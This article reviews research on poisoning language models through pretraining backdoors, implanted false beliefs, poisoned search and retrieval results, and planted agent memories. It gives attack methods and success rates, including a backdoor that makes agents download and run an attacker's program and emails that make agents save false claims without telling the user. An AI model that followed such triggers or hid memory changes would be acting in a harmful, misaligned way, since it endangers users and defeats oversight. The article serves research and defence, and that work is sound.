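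When the researchers stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the success rate of the language-switching backdoor slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they compared only three cases and drew no conclusion about why. Developers can't rely on this effect, because poisoned pages scattered through a real corpus would keep appearing until the end of pretraining.

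Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether a finished chatbot would keep the backdoor, because they did not put their pretrained models through realistic tuning. They also tested only simple behaviours, and a more complex one might require more poisoned documents.

Graf and colleagues combine Souly's figure of 250 documents with the estimate for comments, which raises another difficulty. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is around 50. So 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens of poison, and 250 comments contain roughly 12,500. Neither paper shows that 250 comments would be enough. If the volume of text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 30 times as many comments and would have to try about six million random pages to place them.

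### A backdoor that survives tuning

A 2026 experiment, described in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled one of the gaps that Souly and colleagues had left. Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then tuned them with clean data into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

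The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule in prose, as if describing how a system normally works. Declarations worked considerably better in most configurations. They are also harder to filter because they lack the suspicious conversation format.

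The choice of trigger mattered even more. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which has to reach the agent somehow, for instance on a web page it reads. The team also tried file locations containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. With declarations making up 0.1% of the corpus, the fully tuned 4-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts containing such a location, compared with 10.5% of prompts containing the rare characters. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. But an attacker may well get many attempts, because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger repeatedly.

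Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because without the trigger the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples and did about as well on standard tests as models trained on clean text. The success rate rose with model size. For the file locations, it was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

The 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command for some prompts when poisoned text made up only 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents. The two experiments planted different behaviours, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a backdoor useful to an attacker may not need far more text than one that makes a model output gibberish.

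### Why a false belief is harder to plant

Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so nearly every time the trigger appears in training data, the attacker's chosen behaviour follows. Adding clean text provides almost no counterexamples, which may be why the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor barely grows with the size of the corpus.

Unlike a trigger, the false claim about pelorvane and wine has to compete with other text. The leaflet, pharmacy websites and patients' questions to their doctors all connect the tablet with a warning, and each one trains the model towards the truth. A corpus ten times as large probably contains about ten times as many such pages, so the attacker would have to write more to keep up. The figure of 250 documents for triggers therefore can't simply be applied to false beliefs.

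Graf and colleagues tried to plant a preference between two brands, which is close to a false belief. For each of three pairs, such as Citroën and Renault, they wrote short passages favouring one brand for its comfort, safety or price. They mixed these into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the planted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the models trained on clean text scored slightly above that.

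The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the scores of the smallest and largest models, before and after supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations.

| Planted share of training tokens | 65 million parameters, before tuning | 65 million, after | 1.3 billion parameters, before tuning | 1.3 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
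| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest dose, the largest model shifted by 19.0 points before tuning and by 2.6 points after it. The remaining shift may be partly noise, because it does not rise steadily with the dose and comes from just 20 test comparisons for each pair of brands. The figures in the table are for passages written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Passages without user and assistant labels, which look most like real comments, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 after it.

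Tuning removed more of the preference from larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor survived better in larger ones. A plausible explanation is that tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model compares products, but those conversations don't contain the trigger. But the two teams used different tuning data and different measures, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model is very small by current standards.

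In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, false comparisons persisted, and a tuned 7-billion-parameter model still said that Texas was slightly smaller than California. The researchers wrote all the poisoned text as conversations, which may have helped it last. They also counted any measurable effect as persistence, so a shift as small as 2.6 points might have qualified.

The results before tuning complicate the argument about competition. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so their 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% dose and their 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001% dose received similar amounts of planted text, roughly 260,000 and 280,000 tokens. The two models also shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the second model's corpus was 11 times as large. For these preferences, the amount of planted text seems to have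 mattered more than its share of the corpus, much as it did for Souly's triggers.

This may be because few web pages say whether Citroën is better than Renault, so the planted passages had little to compete with. A drug warning that hundreds of pages repeat should be harder to overturn. If so, claims about obscure products, minor officials or new medicines are easier to plant than claims about well-known ones, and an attacker can choose a subject that few pages cover.

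Even then, the amount of text is a serious obstacle for someone who can only post comments. In the largest model's corpus, the 0.1% dose is about 52 million tokens, or around a million comments. An attacker would have to try more than half a billion random pages to get that many into the corpus, by the HalfLife estimate. The lowest dose would take roughly 10,000 comments and several million pages, and would leave a shift of about two points after tuning.

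### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of false medical claims in the Pile, a dataset used to train language models. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when they made 0.001% of the training data medical misinformation, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language tests did not change.

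The increase is modest, but so was the amount of planted text, and the result suggests that true text does not fully protect a model against planted medical claims. The unchanged scores are unsurprising because a general language test has few questions about any particular medicine, so a model can pass it while giving dangerous advice about one.

Alber and colleagues also counted how often medical terms occur in the Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. This fits the argument about competition. An attacker would find it easier to plant false claims about pelorvane than about blood pressure in general, because the corpus contains much less text about pelorvane. Most of the medical terms came from archives of medical papers and abstracts, which an outsider can't edit like a web page,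 though the bixonimania case shows that a journal can publish a false claim.

To catch harmful answers, the team compared them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the condition it treats. Suppose a model writes that pelorvane is safe with wine. A screening program extracts the drug, the drink and the claimed relation between them, and flags the answer if the graph has no matching link. The review reports that this caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of alarms that were correct. It is lower than 91.9% because the method also flagged a fair number of harmless passages.

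This screening works however the false claim reached the model, and it doesn't require finding the poisoned documents first. But the graph has to be kept accurate and up to date. A true statement about a new medicine would look suspicious until the graph included it, and a false link in the graph would let a false answer through. The method also suits medicine better than most subjects, because few fields have organised their facts so thoroughly.

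### Facts implanted after pretraining

Researchers who want a model to hold a particular false belief usually train a finished chatbot further on synthetic documents, rather than planting the belief in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter model. The belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and implausible claims needed more.

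These numbers are not an estimate of how many pages a web attacker would need to write. In the main experiments, the researchers trained on an equal mix of ordinary web pages and synthetic documents about the false claim, and did no later tuning. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among a vast number of others. The experiments are more useful for showing which features of a claim, or of the text around it, make a model more likely to adopt it.

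The researchers measured the probability the original model assigned to each false claim before any training. This was the best predictor of how firmly training would embed the claim in the model, and it was fairly accurate. The claim that pelorvane is safe with wine would probably become firmly embedded, because many medicines are safe with wine.

The models believed the claims about equally whether the team attributed them to real institutions, invented ones or nobody. Putting a notice at the top of every document saying that its contents were false also made little difference, weakening belief only in the most absurd claims. When asked, the original model could easily recognise from the notice that a document was untrustworthy, but it still learned the claim in training. Osmanovic Thunström's admission in her preprints that bixonimania was made up may therefore have done little to protect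 any model that trained on them.

With the total held at 40,000 documents, models trained on many different kinds of text were much more likely to apply the claim to related problems, such as estimating a quantity that depended on it, than models trained on paraphrases of one account. The two groups did not differ on direct questions. Models trained on the claim only in English also gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. An attacker could therefore write in one language and affect users of another, if the effect survived the rest of training.

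Longer reasoning did not help much either. The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model check its beliefs for contradictions at increasing length, and it revised them in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common recommendation to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still the implanted figure of 450°F. They suspect that current training for reasoning gives models little practice in questioning firmly held beliefs.

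Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. The classifier detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which a user would also find hardest to spot. These included all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended.

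Sutradhar and Roger trained separate 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per model. As a side effect, the models lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. Developers might be able to detect poisoning by testing for this damage, although a small dose of poison in pretraining might cause too little of it to notice.

These experiments include far larger models than the pretraining tests do. Slocum and colleagues compared models of 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones held implanted facts at least as firmly as the smaller ones. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on synthetic conversations, and the largest of these took up the false facts most strongly. Greater ability is therefore no protection once an attacker reaches the last stage of training. The researchers controlled that stage, so their results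 don't show that large models are easy to mislead through web pages.

A contractor who supplies tuning data could be in that position, and so could someone who alters a freely available model and offers it for download. Neither would have to get past crawlers and filters, or worry about later tuning on clean data unless someone else trained the model again. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating 40,000 synthetic documents at only about $80 for each false fact, or $16 with a cheaper model.

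## False pages found by search when a chatbot answers

To plant a false belief in a model's weights, an attacker needs a lot of text and has to wait for a developer to train on it. Attacking a chatbot that searches the web is quicker, because the chatbot can find a page within a day of publication. The page only has to be among the handful that the search returns for one question.

### From a question to an answer

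Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether pelorvane is safe with wine. The model usually decides whether to search. If it searches, it rewrites the question as one or more queries, and a search engine returns pages. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next steps. A ranking program scores the pages for relevance and credibility, the system puts passages from the best ones in the model's context, and the model writes a single answer with links. Chatbot companies reveal little about how they select sources, so outsiders have to infer it from the links.

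Organisations also build chatbots that search a fixed collection, such as a hospital's guidelines. Many of these rank texts by meaning. A program called an encoder turns the question Q into a long list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for each text T in the collection. The system then calculates a score for every text:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the two encoders, and Sim measures how similar two lists of numbers are. The few texts with the highest scores go into the context. A text scores well if it is about the same thing as the question, whether or not it is true, so a page that recommends wine with pelorvane can score as well as the leaflet that forbids it.

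### Data voids

The patient normally has some protection, because the search is likely to return the leaflet, or a pharmacy page that repeats it, alongside the false article. That protection disappears in a data void, a topic with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones fill the search results.

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who first described data voids in search engines, listed five kinds. Breaking news creates a void for a few hours. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people blamed left-wing groups online before officials had released any information, and searches for the town brought up those claims. The other four kinds depend on wording: a newly coined term, a term that has fallen out of use, an unusual phrasing that search engines don't connect with the usual one, and a loaded question that reputable sources haven't addressed.

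An attacker can therefore create a void by coining a phrase. Suppose somebody on a patients' forum praises "vineyard dosing" of pelorvane. Anyone who then asks a chatbot about vineyard dosing is using a phrase that appears only on the attacker's pages. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional results page would give this reader some warning by showing an odd mix of blogs and forums and no reputable source. A chatbot turns the same pages into one fluent answer.

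Chatbots repeated BBC reporter Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking within a day. He had picked a subject that nobody else was writing about. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes a second page, about traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for the subject during their conversation, and Google's AI summary gave her the names and achievements of officers he had invented.

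Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the hot-dog title with her own page, but the AI still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated the original claim, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. If he is right, the first page on a topic that little else covers has an advantage, and debunking its claim can increase that advantage. But this was only one attempt, and it could have failed for other reasons.

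### Poisoning a collection in the laboratory

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on planted text in retrieval. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of retrieved text.) They took a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts and 100 questions with short factual answers. For each question they chose a wrong answer and added five false passages supporting it. The chatbot gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. With two other collections, of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the figures were 99% and 91%.

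Each false passage had to score highly enough for the system to retrieve it into the model's context, and then lead the model to the wrong answer. The researchers wrote a separate part of the passage for each purpose. On the Wikipedia questions, passages with only the retrieval part produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. Passages with only the misleading part did so 69% of the time, although only about half of them reached the context.

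The attack depended on assumptions that favored the attacker. The researchers put the passages straight into the collection, so no editor or spam filter could stop them. The system also retrieved five texts for each question, the same as the number of false ones. In the main test about 96% of the retrieved texts were false, so the model rarely received anything that contradicted them. The collection still contained correct information, but the false passages crowded it out of the results, creating a small data void.

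The 97% therefore shows that the models of that period mostly accepted false information when it filled their context. It is much weaker evidence of how a model weighs one false page against four true ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closer to testing this because it limits the attacker to one poisoned text per question, and its attacks still worked on several datasets.

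### Tests on live search

On the open web, an attacker first has to get a page into the search results. Guerra and colleagues measured how often a single page succeeds. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods, each in a data void, and published one page about each. One falsehood, tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow, was that small aircraft are always red. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every falsehood in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted pages turned up in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%, and nearly all of those answers included both the page's content and a link to it.

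The choice of website made the biggest difference. The table shows how often each system used, cited or listed the planted page.

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Falsehoods tied to breaking news were the most successful, and conspiracy theories were the least. Features that are supposed to make chatbots cite a page, such as statistics and an opening summary, had no detectable effect. The user's tone also made little difference. The planted page appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions and 28% of answers to sceptical ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

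The researchers also found no significant overall difference between the three systems. But the table suggests the systems choose sources differently, since Gemini strongly favoured the established site and ChatGPT did not. Each kind of site hosted different falsehoods, which may explain part of this difference.

A chatbot can use a page without endorsing it. Of the 149 answers that used or cited the planted content, 40 included some warning, for instance that nobody had confirmed the claim. The other 109, about 22% of all answers, passed on the content without caution. The chatbots gave more warnings when the question was sceptical, but Gemini still did so only 29% of the time.

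All these questions contained the planted phrase or claim, so they represent users the attacker has already reached some other way. Someone who asks for a general guide to the airshow would probably never hear about the red aircraft.

An attacker who doesn't own an established site can post on someone else's. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from ten Chinese and English AI search services and found that each service relied heavily on a few web domains, with the top 20 supplying between 20.5% and 70.8% of a service's citations. They then examined 22 publishing platforms connected with widely cited domains. On 15 of them, a new user could open an account and post with little or moderate difficulty.

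When the researchers posted about an invented concept on favoured platforms, eight of the ten services cited the posts within a week. In a separate comparison, no service cited a self-hosted blog within a week, even after 40 posts. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm put up 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited one of them within the hour. The attempt was cheap, but one purchase isn't enough to tell how often such firms succeed.

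This makes blocking harder, because excluding a popular platform from searches would also remove a great many honest posts.

### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign of this kind is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, which uses hundreds of its own websites. It has spread pro-Kremlin material since 2014, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The network has targeted more than 80 countries and regions. Its sites have published millions of items, mainly articles republished from other pro-Kremlin sources, with heavy use of machine translation. Some of this material comes from sanctioned outlets such as RT, and a filter that blocks RT's own site may let the republished copy through.

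In March 2025 DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish company, reported 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian Wikipedia 580 and English Wikipedia 133. Most of the links led to the network's oldest site, which covers Crimea. DFRLab suspects the links were part of a strategy, because they appeared in bursts and in the same kinds of biography across several languages.

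The evidence that the links are part of a strategy is weak. A count of links doesn't show who added them or why. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, many of the articles containing the links document Russian military losses, which a Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to promote. Editors who needed a source for a local event may have used whatever they found in a search. People also link to the network to expose it. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 153 user-written fact-checking notes with such links on the social network X, and most were written to debunk something. The Wikipedia links could still do harm, since a reader may trust a site more after seeing it in a footnote.

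The two organisations also tried a few questions on ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. None of the chatbots warned users about the network's sites, even though some of the sources they listed were reports exposing the network.

### Two audits with different results

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of answers. The audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that far fewer answers, 5%, supported a false claim, and that 8% linked to the network.

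| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Questions | On 15 false stories | 13 questions, each asked 32 times |
| Full list of questions published | No | Yes |
| Main result | About 33% repeated the claim | 5% supported the claim |

Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of choosing obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safety filters. They also say it counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard didn't publish its full questions or its coding rules, so outsiders can't work out how much of the gap each choice explains. But Alyukov and colleagues' results show that both can matter a great deal.

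Three of the 13 questions asked about widely debunked claims, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers linked to the Pravda network. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, and 14 of the 160 answers to them linked to the network. The last five asked about details found only in the network's own stories, such as supposed weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers linked to it.

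The chatbots answered fairly consistently, so the 34 links came from only five pairings of a chatbot with a question. For instance, Copilot linked to the network all eight times it was asked whether a Ukrainian defence official had stolen $46 million. Copilot produced 28 of the links and Grok-2 produced the other six. Because there were so few pairings, replacing two or three questions could have raised or lowered the 8% figure considerably.

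The measured rate depends just as much on how the answers are coded. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim. Ten presented the network's story as one side of "conflicting reports", ten called it unverified, nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, and one said that a Pravda site spreads disinformation. An auditor could therefore report that the network misled the chatbots in 1% of answers, in about 3% if the "conflicting reports" count, or in 8% if any link counts. The middle figure seems fairest, because a reader who is told that reports conflict may well conclude that an invented story could be true.

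Most of the false answers had no visible connection with the network. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to a Pravda site. It may have found the claims elsewhere, learned them in training, or answered a yes-or-no question wrongly by chance.

Timing could also explain some of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, about a month after NewsGuard's report, and developers might have blocked some of the network's sites in between. Newer models have since replaced the four that Alyukov's team tested. Both teams asked only about known falsehoods, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users see the network's claims.

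### Deliberate grooming or gaps in coverage

The American Sunlight Project, which also studies the network, calls its activity "LLM grooming", meaning that it floods the web with false claims so that AI systems will learn them in training or find them in searches. The main evidence is the volume of machine-translated text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* says the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models, and notes that its main site gives crawlers a directory of its pages. The directory is weak evidence, since ordinary websites publish them to help search engines find their pages.

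Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain the results better. They argue that if flooding had worked, the links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, including broad ones, but they appeared only where reputable coverage was scarce. The network also doesn't seem to target those gaps, since it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The researchers admit that their sample was small and that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids.

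Both explanations can be true, because grooming describes what the network's owners want, while data voids explain where they succeed. A network that republishes everything in dozens of languages will become the only source on some subjects without choosing them. If so, the answers to the broad questions show that flooding fails where good sources exist, but they don't show that nobody was trying to groom chatbots. Better reporting on neglected subjects would then help regardless of what the owners intend.

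The links in these answers mostly show what the chatbots' searches returned, and very little about what the models had learned in training. In April 2026 DFRLab looked for the network in the Common Crawl web archive, which held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 pieces a year later. Common Crawl saves about two billion pages in each monthly release, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up one page in 50,000, and developers' filters would then discard many of them.

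To find out whether archived propaganda affects a model, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a known article and checked whether the model could complete it. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab tested older propaganda. Common Crawl had archived a January 2023 RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

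A Chinese network called Glassbridge left even less article text in Common Crawl's web archive. Its sites load articles with scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run, and the archived copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Paid press releases on the same sites load normally, and the model could recite one from a Chinese state broadcaster.

DFRLab concludes that the Pravda material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Its own results don't support that much confidence, since it could detect no trace of 10,000 archived pages from Reliable Russian News. Testing whether a model can recite an article also doesn't show whether the model will present its claims as true. A model that can complete RT's article might still answer, when asked directly, that the laboratories story is false, and another might have learned the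 claim from many different wordings without being able to recite any of them.

As with false claims about little-known medicines, the network's pages would probably affect training most on subjects that few other pages cover, such as the alleged laboratories in Armenia. A direct test would be to train one model on a corpus that includes the network's pages and another on the same corpus without them, then ask each model the broad and the narrow questions with web search turned off.

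## False entries in an assistant's own memory

A false web page affects a chatbot only while searches return it. But if an assistant saves the page's claim in its persistent memory, it can keep treating the claim as one of its own notes after the page is gone.

### What assistants save

Chat assistants mostly save facts about their users. Microsoft (2026), on its security blog, lists preferences (such as writing style), details of past projects and contacts, and standing instructions (such as always citing sources). Dash and colleagues, in a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, sort agents' long-term memory into three types. Factual memory contains statements about the user or the world. Experience memory records what the agent did in past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory contains step-by-step instructions, often called skills, that the agent follows when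 a similar task comes up. A false skill can do more damage than a false fact because it directly controls what the agent does.

Some agents keep all this in ordinary text files. OpenClaw, the software that ran the TomWikiAssist account on Wikipedia, has files for the user's profile, the agent's identity and lasting memories, plus a dated file of notes for each day. Other agents use a database of extracted facts or linked notes.

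Agents also differ in how they read their memory. Some load certain files at the start of every session, so a false entry in one of those files is always in the model's context. Others search their memory for entries relevant to the current task, so a false entry has to compete with true ones to be retrieved.

### How outside text becomes a saved note

Suppose a patient who takes pelorvane lets an assistant read her email. A message made to look like a clinic newsletter says that patients on pelorvane can drink wine. The assistant summarises her inbox and saves a note that wine is fine with her tablets. A month later she asks for a dinner menu, and the assistant suggests a wine for each course. The email is no longer in the assistant's context, and the patient may never have read it.

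Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which text like this can enter memory:

- **Explicit instruction.** The text tells the assistant to remember something, and it does.
- **Standing rule.** The developer has told the assistant to save whatever seems relevant or important, and it decides that the claim qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The assistant condenses a long or finished session into notes and includes the claim.
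- **Skill-writing.** After finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps as a reusable skill, including any step that an outsider slipped in.

They trace these openings to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably tell instructions from data or keep track of where a statement came from. Two are in the developer's written instructions, which are vague about what to save and don't tell the model to treat outside text differently when it summarizes a session.

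The remaining five are in the surrounding software. It mixes text from all sources in one context, and it saves both entries and new skills without checking them. Outsiders can also trigger compaction by supplying long texts. Finally, some agents revise their skills after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as sound, so a planted step becomes more established every time the agent follows it.

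### Six attacks on two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent did an ordinary task that involved text containing a planted instruction, and a second model then checked whether that instruction was in the agent's memory. If it was, the researchers started a new session with a related request to see whether the agent followed the planted instruction.

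| Attack | OpenClaw saved it | OpenClaw used it, once saved | Hermes saved it | Hermes used it, once saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Instruction that takes effect when the user gives a routine "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated so that it survives compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact written as ordinary information | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
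| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Task that leads the agent to write a bad skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

An attack has to succeed at both steps. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from the software and its instructions. Hermes saves more freely, condenses its notes once they reach just 2,200 characters, and loads its memory at the start of every session. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw read its memory only when it chose to run a search.

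The rates could be quite different with another model. The test was also artificial because the agent mostly received text from emails, Slack messages and web pages in a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A deployed agent would fetch the text itself.

### Recommendations planted by companies

Companies already try to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts for doing this, from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

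Most of the prompts were behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some companies also included whole passages of marketing copy. Website owners can add such a button with free software whose makers advertise it as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

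Unlike an instruction hidden in a web page, this request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a defence that distrusts only outside text could miss it. Microsoft also points out that an assistant that trusts a site may extend that trust to strangers' comments there.

The count shows that companies are trying this, but Microsoft doesn't report how many attempts worked. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its assistant, Copilot. The sample came from email traffic, so it is weak evidence of how common the buttons are on the web.

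### One email to a personal agent

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a stealthier attack, in which one email plants a false memory without the user noticing. They trained a small language model called MemGhost to write these emails, giving it a higher reward when a simulated agent saved the false claim and gave no sign of this in its reply. In the tests, MemGhost had one attempt at each real agent, with no feedback.

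An attack succeeded only if the agent saved the claim, its reply didn't reveal this, and the claim affected its answer in a later session. The researchers used 56 false claims that MemGhost had not trained on. The agent read the email either during a scheduled inbox check while the user was away or when the user asked for a summary.

| Model running the agent | Success, scheduled check | Success, user asked |
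|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |

Five handwritten attacks, each based on a blunt request to save the claim and not mention it, never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. These models can evidently resist crude attacks and still be vulnerable to well-written ones.

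MiniMax-M2.5 has the lowest figure in the table because it often printed its reasoning in the reply, where the user could see that it had saved the claim. It still saved the claim in 98.2% of cases when the user asked for a summary. Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model more pleasant to use, but it also makes this attack harder for the user to notice.

These rates depend partly on how the tests were set up. The researchers wrote 200 test cases, put the false claim from each directly into the memory of an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 cases in which the claim changed the agent's later behaviour. They split these between training and testing. A false claim that reached memory was therefore likely to change behaviour, at least in that agent, and a claim chosen at random would probably do so less often. The emails also reached the inbox without passing through a spam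 filter, and every agent started with a clean memory.

Even so, 87.5% is far higher than the 5% that MPBench implies for OpenClaw. The model was different, and MemGhost's emails were far more refined than a fixed set of test texts. MemGhost also received five times as much reward when a claim was saved in a file that the agent loads every session than when it was saved in notes that the agent has to search. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenClaw as loading its main memory files every time, so many of these claims would not have needed a search.

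The attack didn't depend on start-up files, however. When the researchers replaced them with Mem0, a searchable database, it still succeeded in 85.7% of scheduled checks on both OpenClaw and Hermes. The memory was otherwise clean, so a search would have found little besides the false entries.

### Memories that already hold true entries

Earlier studies also reported high success rates, but their assumptions helped the attacker in other ways. *AgentPoison* (2024) optimised a trigger so that questions containing it would retrieve the attacker's records. The attack required the attacker to put those records directly into the agent's memory.

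Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed this requirement with an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users, such as a hospital's records assistant. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent looks up B and saves the exchange as an example for future use. The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter remarks, until the agent has saved an ordinary-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves that example and may follow it and look up B instead. On average, the agents produced the wrong reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and 76.8% of the victims' later ones.

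A working hospital assistant would have many true entries in its memory, and the evidence on whether these protect it is mixed. Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless questions by other users from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it hardly changed for a shopping agent. They suspect the rate fell most on the first set because its questions are short and similar, which makes the attacker's examples harder to retrieve.

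Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much bigger effect with far fewer entries. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% of the time against a small Llama model. The rates fell to about 7% and zero when the memory already held six true entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

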